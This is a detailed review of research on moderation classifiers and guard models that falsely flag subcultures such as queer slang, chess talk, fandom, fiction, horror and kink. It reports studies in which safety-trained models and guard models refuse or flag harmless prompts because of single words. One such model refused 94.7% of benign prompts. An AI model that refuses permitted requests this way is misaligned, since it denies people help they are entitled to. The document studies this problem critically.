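An outsider can mistake a harmless word for a slur that is spelled the same way. The slur against transgender people that Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) studied in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* is also short for "transmission" in car forums, and skateboarders use it for "transition". They gathered 39,811 Reddit comments containing slurs against gay, Black or transgender people from about 2,700 subreddits, some supportive of the targeted groups, some hostile and some general. Twenty annotators trained for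 two days, then worked in pairs that differed as much as possible in sexuality, ethnicity and gender.

| Use of the word | Comments | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 52% |
| Quoting, discussing or objecting to the slur, and similar uses | 16,729 | 42% |
| A different word with the same spelling | 1,998 | 5% |
| Reclaimed by the targeted group | 553 | 1% |

Using these words as weak labels for abuse would mislabel 48% of the comments. The error rate on Reddit as a whole could be quite different, because the researchers included supportive forums to find harmless uses.

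Even trained annotators mislabelled comments when they saw them without context. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where transgender people parody talk about transgender topics, and relabelled them with access to the full thread and each commenter's history. This changed 44 of the labels. A parody forum is an extreme case, but in-jokes and role play are common in other subcultures.

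The forum's name can supply a little of the missing context. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the same corpus. Given only the comments, it classified 47.2% of the reclaimed uses as derogatory. When they added the subreddit's name to each comment, this fell to 39.6%, and the model still caught 88% of the derogatory comments. The improvement is modest, about 42 comments out of 553. It also depends on human labels, because the model used the forum's name only as an extra clue for judging each comment. A weak label is determined by the forum alone.

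### Members who disagree with each other

An obvious remedy is to recruit annotators from the community itself. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues tested whether such annotators agree with each other. The 21 participants came from networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Each read 100 posts containing a slur that some people in their own community have reclaimed, using it among themselves as a sign of friendship or pride. Participants decided whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the community and then assuming that the author did not.

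Agreement was low on every question. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, never rose above 0.33. On whether to report a post by a fellow member, it was between 0.17 and 0.20. One person took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another saw no meaning in it. A transgender interviewee avoided the slur against gay men, feeling that it was for gay men who aren't transgender to reclaim.

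Part of the disagreement may come from the task. The participants had no training, some found the questions confusing, and the sample was small. The trained pairs who worked on the Reddit slur corpus agreed much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. But training also teaches people to apply the same interpretation. Even with it, the pairs disagreed on 68% of the comments that ended up in the reclaimed category, compared with 9% of the derogatory ones. The interviews in the 2026 study suggest that people's histories with a word shape how they read it, and clearer instructions wouldn't change that.

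Many reclaimed uses have no single correct label. A dataset that keeps only the majority's answer hides the disagreement, and a classifier trained on it learns one side's view as the correct answer. Chance and colleagues found a related problem when they compared Perspective's scores for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was not Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Perspective receives only the text, so it gives both authors the same score, which is much closer to annotators' judgments of posts by non-Black authors.

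Names of fabrics, costumes and genres are probably less contested, because most have no history as insults. None of these studies tested them.

### Broad categories on Bluesky

A label can follow the written policy and still associate a subculture with harm. The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues collected 10.7 million labels that Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. Four kinds of label cover sexual material. The researchers grouped similar posts and described each group using a language model that also accepts images.

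| Bluesky label | Posts | Default action | Examples of what the groups contained |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | Hide | Explicit photos and videos, drawn anime and furry pornography |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | Warn | Suggestive photos, anime fan art |
| Nudity | 271,246 | Show | Art photography, life drawing, naturism |
| Sexual-figurative | 134,942 | Show | Anime, furry and digitally drawn characters with exaggerated sexual features |

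Bluesky defines "sexual-figurative" as art with explicit or suggestive sexual themes. Many of the posts with this label come from fans of franchises such as Pokémon and Final Fantasy, and from artists who draw characters on commission. This description leaves out the 52.9% of posts that didn't fit into any group.

Half of the "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of posting, which suggests that software applied them, while the median delay for "sexual-figurative" was 10.8 days. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to appeals, citing a report in which Bluesky said it mostly used the "sexual-figurative" label when people contested the software's misclassification of figurative art. The label is therefore often a correction, and posts that carry it stay visible by default.

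The label "graphic-media", used for explicit or potentially disturbing images, also affects horror fans. The groups under it included stills from horror films as well as photographs of people killed in Gaza and Ukraine. The researchers checked 111 posts with this label and judged about 20% of them safe.

Singh and colleagues didn't train a classifier on these labels, so we can only infer what one would learn. Suppose a developer merges the four sexual labels into one harmful class and picks safe examples at random from unlabelled posts. Furry and anime characters would be common in the harmful class and rare in the safe one. The model could then separate many examples by drawing style, or by words such as "furry" and "commission", without learning to recognise sexual content. It would probably flag some pictures of fully dressed cartoon foxes. Merging the labels would also undo the corrections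 that artists had won by appealing.

A classifier that reads only text would be in an even worse position. About 90% of the 134,942 "sexual-figurative" posts include images, and only nine consist of text alone. In most cases the picture must be the reason for the label, but the classifier would get only the accompanying text, which may be just a notice that the artist is taking orders.

Harmless pictures from the same art scenes would be useful as safe examples, but someone would have to check them first, because an unlabelled post isn't necessarily safe. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 that broke Bluesky's rules, and Bluesky had labelled only six of them.

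### Correct labels used for another purpose

Platforms can fairly reply to much of this criticism that their labels correctly state their policies. When the researchers checked 111 "sexual-figurative" posts against Bluesky's rules, they agreed that 95.5% needed some kind of harm label. The label lets people filter out erotic drawings without hiding them from everyone else. Reddit similarly asks people, in its content policy, to label communities properly so that users have predictable experiences. An adult flag on a latex clothing forum can accurately warn visitors about what they might see, even if most of the posts are about washing and repairs. On this view, the fault lies with a developer who treats that warning as a judgment of every post in the forum.

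The reply is convincing for "sexual-figurative" and for honestly set forum flags. It doesn't justify the flags that Reddit considered wrong in 2023, or the labels that Bluesky's software wrongly applied to film stills and body art. Bluesky also withdraws some labels. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 withdrawn post labels, and for "sexual" the median withdrawal came 3.4 days after the post. A developer who downloads labels only once, soon after people post, will keep many that Bluesky later withdrew.

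Before reusing a platform's labels, a developer can have someone check a sample of the posts against the new rule. For the invented dataset, 50 of the 500 latex posts from the adult-flagged forum would be enough. Roughly 30 would be about sizes, repairs or washing.

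## How training makes a classifier rely on single words and topics

A developer who skips that check trains the classifier on the mislabelled posts, which can teach it to treat "latex" as a sign of harm, just as a skewed choice of sources can. A word-count model shows how much a single word can matter. It learns one number for each word and adds up the numbers for the words in a post.

### One word in a word-count model

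Naive Bayes, a standard model of this kind, works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(harm) / P(harmless). Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% probability of harm. The model starts from the log-odds for the training set as a whole and adds the logarithm of each word's likelihood ratio:

log-odds(harm | post) = log-odds(harm) + Σ ln [P(*w* | harm) / P(*w* | harmless)]

In the invented platform's scraped training set, half the posts are harmful, so the log-odds of harm start at 0. "Latex" occurs 20 times as often in harmful examples as in safe ones, so the word adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to them. Suppose someone asks how to store a latex dress, and the other words in the question put the probability of harm at 12%, or log-odds of −2.0. Adding 3.0 brings the log-odds to 1.0 and the probability to 73%, so a filter with a 50% threshold blocks the question.

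On the platform itself, the word's likelihood ratio is 5.2, which adds only 1.65. With that value, the same question would score 41% and stay up. The difference comes entirely from taking the harmful and safe examples from other sites.

Naive Bayes also treats every word as separate evidence. If the question mentions talc as well, and "talc" occurs three times as often in the harmful examples, the score rises from 73% to 89%. But people who look after latex clothing often use both words, so the model counts much the same evidence twice.

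### Why training favours an easy cue

Logistic regression and neural networks start with rough weights and adjust them repeatedly to reduce the average error over all training posts. In logistic regression, each post changes the weights of its words in proportion to the post's label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) minus the score the model currently gives it.

The invented training set has 420 posts with "latex", 400 harmful and 20 harmless. If every score starts at 50%, each harmful post raises the word's weight by 0.5 units and each harmless one lowers it by 0.5, for a net rise of 190. If no other word helped, the weight would settle where these posts score about 95%, because 400 increases of 0.05 then roughly balance 20 decreases of 0.95. By then, each harmful post changes the weights of its other words only a tenth as much as it did at first. The model has almost stopped learning from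 those posts, although it may not have learned which phrases make them explicit. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same effect in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their error drops as soon as they recognise a familiar phrase, even if they have learned nothing about the deeper meaning.

The 20 harmless posts are too few to change this. A model that flagged every post containing "latex" would get all 20 wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the 20,000 training posts.

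A large network could still learn to tell advertisements from washing tips and get all 420 posts right. Whether it does depends partly on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data in which they controlled how hard each feature was to use. One feature separated the two classes with a single cut-off, while the others needed several because the classes alternated along the scale.

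The networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers scrambled all the complex features, the networks still ranked the examples perfectly, but when they scrambled the simple one, the networks did no better than guessing. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. In another test, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while each complex feature was 100% accurate. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. When the researchers removed that feature from the data, the networks reached 100%.

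Checking for "latex" is a simple rule in this sense, while recognising an advertisement for explicit videos takes a combination of words. But Shah and colleagues used artificial data, and they only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) similarly shows that the usual training method can produce a model that relies on a less predictive shortcut even when a perfectly predictive feature is available, and traces this to the way training maximises the margin between the classes.

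How strong does a cue have to be to win? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear model:

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s is the strength of the spurious cue, β_c is the strength of the genuine feature, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. When α is 95%, the classifier relies more on the cue than on the genuine feature once the cue is about 1.1 times as strong. When α is 75%, the cue has to be more than twice as strong. The formula assumes that the cue points toward one label or the other in every example, but "latex" is absent from 98% of the invented training set, so the formula can't predict exactly when a classifier will rely more on a rare word.

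More data can help a model stop relying on a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, where a description is a rule plus a list of its exceptions. A one-word rule with 20 exceptions is short, but as the dataset grows, the exceptions accumulate until a more complicated rule gives a shorter description overall. Neural networks behaved as predicted on a partly artificial benchmark. For a small subculture, the data may never contain enough harmless exceptions to make the more complicated rule worthwhile.

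Networks may favour frequent patterns more than simple ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, raises this possibility and cites evidence that language models learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early in training. If frequency matters more, a classifier would be less likely to rely on the name of a tiny music scene than on a common word.

### Associations from pretraining

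Developers build most current classifiers by taking a language model trained on large amounts of web text and fine-tuning it on labelled examples. The model may link a word with sexual or violent material before fine-tuning, but it is less clear whether such links survive the process.

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers trained a language model to reduce known biases, replaced its final layer, and then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way for tasks such as detecting hate speech. According to *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, the reduction carried over to the fine-tuned model, but correcting the classifier directly worked better. Other studies found no effect of the language model's biases on the finished classifier. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) calls those findings inconclusive because the bias measures were unreliable.

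A better language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT and its more thoroughly pretrained successor RoBERTa on about 269,000 news-site comments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as religions or sexual orientations. BERT classified 93% of all comments correctly but only 59% of those in its worst group. RoBERTa classified 56% correctly in its worst group. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa did not rely on three misleading cues that BERT used. For toxicity, however, both models used all ten of the surface cues that the researchers tested, six of which contained identity words.

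### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no word should predict the label by itself in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. A model that predicts praise from the word alone relies on how reviewers tend to write, without interpreting the sentence. If two labels are equally common, P(*y* | *w*) should be 0.5 for every word *w*.

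They test each word with a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. For "latex" in the invented scraped set, n is 420, p̂ is 0.952 and p₀ is 0.5, so z is 18.5. The misspelling that occurs in two harmful posts has a z of only 1.4. Gardner and colleagues set a strict cut-off, a z of about 5, to allow for testing 28,000 words at once. A word that appears in 10,000 posts would pass it if just 52.5% of them were harmful, a deviation that would rank near the bottom by PMI.

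They attribute such deviations to biased collection. Suppose that harmful and harmless posts containing a word are equally common, but collectors discard each harmless one with probability r. The harmful share of the posts they keep is then 1 / (2 − r). The 95% share for "latex" corresponds to discarding about 95% of the harmless posts that mention it. Collecting more posts in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring the share closer to 50%. A larger dataset may still give a network enough exceptions to learn a better rule, but it doesn't weaken the word's association with harm.

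To test whether trained models are affected, Gardner and colleagues gave them single words instead of full sentences. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On a large dataset, the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 lowest. The difference was only 2 points on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. The highest-scoring words included ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". However, a lone word is an unnatural input, and models may treat it differently in a sentence.

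In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) raises a stronger objection to the standard itself, using a small artificial grammar to show that almost every word will correlate with some label, even when the data is collected without bias. In reviews by people who like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" may both correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the link between "pizza" and praise is likely to break when the classifier moves to new reviewers. Statistics alone can't separate the two cases, so someone who knows the subject has to. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that words which partly determine the label are the more common kind.

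Eisenstein's position is more useful for moderation. Replacing "latex" with "cotton" in a question about storing a dress wouldn't change whether the question broke a rule, so a classifier should ignore the difference. A slur is evidence of abuse, and a filter that gave it no weight would miss a lot of abuse. But many comments in the Reddit slur corpus weren't derogatory, which supports Gardner and colleagues' point that even a slur shouldn't be enough by itself to classify a comment as abusive.

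### Keywords in guard models

Guard models may rely on single words even though they can read whole sentences. To test this, *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) ranked the words in the training data of two guard models, WildGuard and NemoGuard, by LMI, the score that combines how strongly and how often a word occurs with a label. In WildGuard's data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words such as "write", "create" and "generate" were associated with harmful prompts. Much of the data is synthetic, with safe prompts usually written as questions and harmful ones as commands.

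The researchers then made lists of between 1 and 100 words drawn at random from the 100 most associated with harm. The lists had no meaning and contained no request, so the correct verdict was "safe". Both models rejected more of them as the lists got longer, and rejected them more often than lists of random words, which were needed for comparison because a guard model might find any gibberish suspicious. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the shortcut, since some of the words, such as "controversial" and "target", have meanings that a careful reader might also find worrying. Some cues have the opposite effect and make a model more likely to accept harmful text.

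Six benchmarks gave a more realistic test. The table shows how much of the wording in their safe prompts came from each list, and WildGuard's precision on all the prompts.

| Dataset | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harm-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
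| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |

Tasawong and colleagues point out that WildGuard was most precise on XSTest, where the safe prompts have nearly the same mix of words as in training. The other benchmarks fit this pattern less well. JailbreakBench has the fewest safe-associated words but only the third-highest precision, and precision also depends on how many of a benchmark's prompts are harmful. WildGuard must also have used more than these words, because it caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts even though they have 36.2% safe-associated words and 13.5% harm-associated ones, roughly the reverse of the harmful prompts in the training data.

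The researchers also tried to subtract the influence of the keywords without retraining the model. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentence, and took the model's output on the shuffled version as an estimate of what the words contribute by themselves:

corrected score = *f*(prompt) − α λ *f*(shuffled prompt)

Here *f* is the model's raw output, λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. Correcting for harm-associated words gave these averages over the six benchmarks:

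| Strength α | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no correction) | 69.2% | 93.6% | 79.6 |
| 0.4 | 71.5% | 92.2% | 80.5 |
| 0.8 | 73.9% | 89.1% | 80.8 |
| 1.0 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 80.2 |

At full strength, the correction reduced the share of flags that were wrong from 30.8% to 25.0%, but it more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that got through, from 6.4% to 13.7%. A correction of 0.4 seems a better trade-off, raising precision by 2.3 points and lowering recall by 1.4. At either strength, the method only removes evidence. Tasawong and colleagues say it doesn't teach a model to recognise intent, and they recommend addressing the problem during training.

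These shortcuts are mostly common words and sentence forms with little connection to any subculture, partly because LMI favours frequent words and the test used only the top 100. The same models could rely heavily on the name of a costume style even if it ranked far below the top 100.

### False positives without an offensive word

A classifier can also link a whole topic with harm and flag posts that contain none of the words a person would think to check. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 78,000 harmless comments from three datasets. They describe roughly half of its false positives as containing no insult, slur or profanity. By their counts, the share was 42% when GPT-4o answered yes or no, 54% when a toxicity rating of 3 out of 5 was enough for a flag, and 24% when the rating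 had to be at least 4.

With the yes-or-no question, GPT-4o still flagged about 50% of the harmless comments that contained an offensive word, compared with 7% of those that didn't. Comments without offensive words accounted for so many of the errors because there were more than five times as many of them. Another OpenAI model had sorted the comments into the two groups, and it may have misclassified some that contained unfamiliar slang insults.

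To find out which topics were involved, the researchers took short harmless comments that a model had flagged and asked the same model to imagine who had written each one and in what situation. They then measured how similar in meaning each topic was to the imagined scene and to the original comment. The gap between the two for topic *t* is

g = similarity(*t*, scene) − similarity(*t*, comment)

The amplification index is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative gap. If the imagined scene is closer to politics than the comment is in 70% of cases and further away in 30%, the index for politics is 0.4. Subtracting the index for harmless comments that the model correctly passed shows which topics are typical of its mistakes.

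Debate, conspiracy and politics stood out in all three models tested, while racial topics showed little difference. GPT-4 Turbo had stronger topic patterns than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it made fewer mistakes. The imagined scenes don't explain the original verdicts, because a model could add politics to its stories without using politics to judge comments.

The researchers therefore ran a more direct test. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, changing only the topic and speaker, and measured how often each model wrongly flagged the result.

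| Introduction attributes the comment to | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Someone discussing "something" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A politician discussing politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat discussing politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican discussing politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |
| A colleague discussing the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |

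The topic and speaker affected some verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than twice as many false flags when the speaker was a Republican as with the neutral introduction, but no change exceeded 1.2 percentage points. Its verdicts changed the most of any model's, even though its mistakes had shown the weakest topic patterns. This mismatch is a reason to trust the results from the introductions more than the amplification index. The test can't fully separate the effect of the topic from that of the speaker, because both changed together.

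### Tests from 2026

The models in that table date from 2023 or 2024, but newer ones also react to single words. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge 1.25 million news-site comments. Among comments that most crowd workers had considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. The figures for a single crowd worker were 6% and 10%. The pattern held among comments of similar length and among those in which no worker had found anything objectionable.

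Part of the effect comes from the word "you" itself. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. One such reply recommended an "awesome article", and Haiku flagged it as toxic only in the version with "you". Haiku received instructions but no labelled comments to learn from, so it must have picked up the association in earlier training.

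Haiku was also much stricter than the crowd, flagging 22% of all comments while the crowd found 7.6% toxic. To remove that difference, Yue and Vance set each of seven language models to flag as many comments as the crowd did. All seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none.

Safety training can have a similar effect on models that answer questions themselves. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests. It refused 98.7% of 150 harmful prompts, but also 94.7% of 150 harmless prompts that reused their sensitive words for purposes such as education or security checks. After the researchers trained the same model with a method designed to prevent such shortcuts, it refused 32.7% of the harmless prompts and still refused 98.0% of the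 harmful ones. The model was therefore large enough to distinguish most of the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, but its original training had not taught it to do so.

Specialised guard models may produce fewer false positives. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), all four guard models tested had a lower average false positive rate than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%. But the guard models could miss more harmful text outside the categories they were designed for. A low false positive rate is also not enough to show that a model works well. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model with few false positives, did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is plainly hostile but contains no slur.

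## Which communities are wrongly flagged, and what the errors do to later datasets

To measure how often a classifier wrongly flags a community, researchers need posts from that community that people have read and judged harmless. Such collections exist for some communities, but for others the evidence comes from moderators' experience or an analogy with a similar group.

### Queer and drag slang

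*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of this kind for queer slang. The researchers took terms from glossaries and Wiktionary and searched subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts for sentences containing them. Most of the nearly 198,000 results used a word in its everyday sense, because slang terms such as "read" and "mother" are also ordinary words. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini picked out the likely slang uses, and the researchers read 5,973 of them. They kept 3,405 sentences that used the slang sense and that they judged harmless. These sentences cover more than 500 terms.

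Any flag on these sentences is a false positive. At a threshold of 0.5, a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2% of them. The toxicity filter for Dolma, an open corpus for training language models, flagged 7.8%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some other terms scored just as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone slyly) and "drag family" (a group of performers who support each other like relatives). Slang from African-American and Latine communities scored higher than slang with no link to an ethnic group.

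Without an error rate for similar sentences in standard English, these figures can't show how many of the errors come from the slang itself. The label "harmless" is also partly one person's judgment, since a single researcher read most of the sentences. Volunteers, many of them queer, later labelled a sample and mostly agreed.

The team also assembled 790 sentences, half harmful and half harmless, to test four classifiers. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

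| Classifier | Harmful sentences flagged (of 395) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 395) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dolma's toxicity filter | 116 (29%) | 25 (6%) |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 216 (55%) | 48 (12%) |
| Detoxify | 217 (55%) | 53 (13%) |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 316 (80%) | 121 (31%) |

Dolma's filter looks gentle on queer slang mainly because it flags so little of anything. It missed 71% of the harmful sentences.

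### Chess

On June 28, 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's popular chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within a day and never gave a specific reason. Radić suspected that a filter had wrongly flagged talk of "black against white". In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) tested two hate speech classifiers for that mistake on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One classifier was trained on tweets and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum.

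The researchers read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. They judged 11.9% to be hate speech and 82.4% not to be, and couldn't decide on the rest. One of the wrongly flagged comments called White's attack on Black "brutal".

The 82.4% counts only flagged comments, so it is not a false positive rate. The Twitter-trained classifier flagged 1.25% of all comments. In a sample of 100 of its flags, 87 were wrong, so it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of all comments, compared with about 0.35% for the other classifier. Both rates are far lower than the one in Wiegand and colleagues' football test. But a rate of 1.1% would still mean about 4,600 wrong flags on Radić's channel alone, which had 420,350 comments.

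Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have caused the errors, but they didn't test this by replacing the words. Their study also doesn't establish why YouTube blocked the channel, because neither classifier was YouTube's.

### Reclaimed slurs

The newest measurements, in Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), concern reclaimed slurs. The researchers reused the 300 posts from the earlier study of annotators, on which community members had disagreed widely. Of these, 100 contain slurs against Black people, 100 against women and 100 against gay men. The researchers tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose models and the older Perspective API. They compared each system's classification with the majority view of at least five annotators from the relevant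 community, who considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed.

Agreement was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa over all three slurs ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 (a negative value means less agreement than chance). The systems did best on the slur against women. On the slur against Black people, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use.

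WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost all the derogatory ones as harmful. This is partly because its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers gave it social media posts. Llama Guard 3's errors are harder to explain, because its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people". It still put reclaimed and derogatory uses in largely the same category.

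The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the systems. Annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, while WildGuard, for example, had only the text. When annotators disagree this much, no system can match the majority view closely except by luck. These are good reasons not to treat a low kappa as an error rate, but they don't explain why the systems did so much worse on one slur than on the others.

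### Games, sport and fandom

The evidence for gaming, sport and fandom comes from moderators' experience. For *Needling Through the Threads*, Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked ten Reddit moderators to try a tool that highlights comments with high Perspective toxicity scores. The moderators ran forums about games, sport, anime, television and other subjects, most with several hundred thousand members or more.

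Six of the ten said that their community's language makes automatic toxicity detection harder. A gaming forum moderator said phrases that look toxic can be praise among players. A sports moderator mentioned emotional talk about matches, and moderators of a television forum and another gaming forum pointed to jargon and fictional events. For instance, someone who doesn't know the show could misread a comment about killing a character.

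These reports are credible because the moderators had an average of 6.5 years' experience and looked at recent comments from their own forums. But Liu and colleagues were evaluating the tool and didn't count false positives. The tool's default threshold was only 0.2, low enough to highlight many mild comments. Moderators kept adjusting the threshold, and eight of the ten still found the toxicity scores useful. The interviews show that people who run such forums are familiar with the problem, but they don't show how common it is.

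### Fiction, restricted books and horror

Classifiers flag fiction much more often than other writing, but it is unclear how many of those flags are wrong. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT models from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat labels a conversation toxic if OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify flagged any part of it. Of the 195,271 conversations that asked for fiction, about half of them for fan fiction, 35% were labeled toxic, compared with 7% of the rest, as calculated from the published counts.

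Much of this fiction was sexual. The language model that sorted the conversations marked 27% of the fiction as explicit, but it found only 69% of the explicit conversations in a hand-checked sample. Sexual content could therefore account for most of the toxic labels. Nobody checked whether those labels were correct, and 2% of the users wrote more than 80% of the fiction requests, so the figures largely reflect what that small group asked for.

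Filters can also let through fiction they are supposed to catch. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations with its models by subject. Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group for unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. Anthropic listed both groups as possible cases of harm that the classifiers missed.

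*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tests a related association, between a book's reputation and sexual content. The researchers chose 200 books that people had tried to have restricted in American schools or libraries and 200 with no such record. They asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, 17 questions about each book.

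| Books | Responses mentioning sexual content | Estimated share of books containing it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Challenged | 87.5% | 60–70% |
| Not challenged | 44.5% | about 5% |

Yu and colleagues' averages suggest that the models understated the real difference between the two groups, although the researchers conclude that the models exaggerated it. The true gap is about 60 percentage points, while the gap in the responses is 43. The models brought up sexual content too often for both groups, and the excess was larger for the unchallenged books.

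Part of that excess may come from the method. The researchers counted keywords, so a response saying that a novel has no sexual content could count as a mention of it. Several questions also came from worried parents or teachers, which makes remarks about suitability more likely. The models refused to answer only 30 times in 40,800 attempts, so the study is better evidence of how models describe books than of what a filter would block.

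The direct evidence about horror comes from images. Singh and colleagues found film stills among the posts that Bluesky had wrongly labelled "graphic-media". These mistakes probably happen because a commercial classifier scores each image for about a hundred visual features, such as "very bloody", and fixed rules turn some of those scores into labels. Such a system can score stage blood and real blood the same way. This evidence doesn't show whether text classifiers make the same mistake with horror stories.

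### Kink, furry art, alternative fashion and lyrics

Singh and colleagues checked 111 posts that carried Bluesky's "porn" label and agreed that all of them were unsafe, so the true share of wrong labels is probably below 3%. The label covers kink and fetish pornography as well as erotic furry art, so the researchers' sample came from a pool that included these communities' explicit pictures. But a check of flagged pictures is little evidence of how often text is wrongly flagged, and many conversations in kink communities are about equipment, safety or events.

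*Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the words themselves. To find intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent, the researchers searched five adult Reddit forums, including two for couples who enjoy sharing a partner. Their search terms included "leak", "voyeur", "unaware" and "hidden camera", along with general ones such as "fake" and "password". At least two of three annotators judged 298 of the 3,718 matching posts to be non-consensual. A filter that relied on these terms alone would have been wrong about 92% of the posts it flagged.

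This is strong evidence against using such a list by itself. It isn't a false positive rate for kink vocabulary, because the list mixed sexual terms with everyday ones and the researchers used it only to choose posts for people to read. The classifier they then trained on the annotated posts found 86% of the non-consensual ones.

The best evidence on furry art is still the appeals that artists won on Bluesky. Those appeals show that the software wrongly flagged some harmless furry art, but not what share of it.

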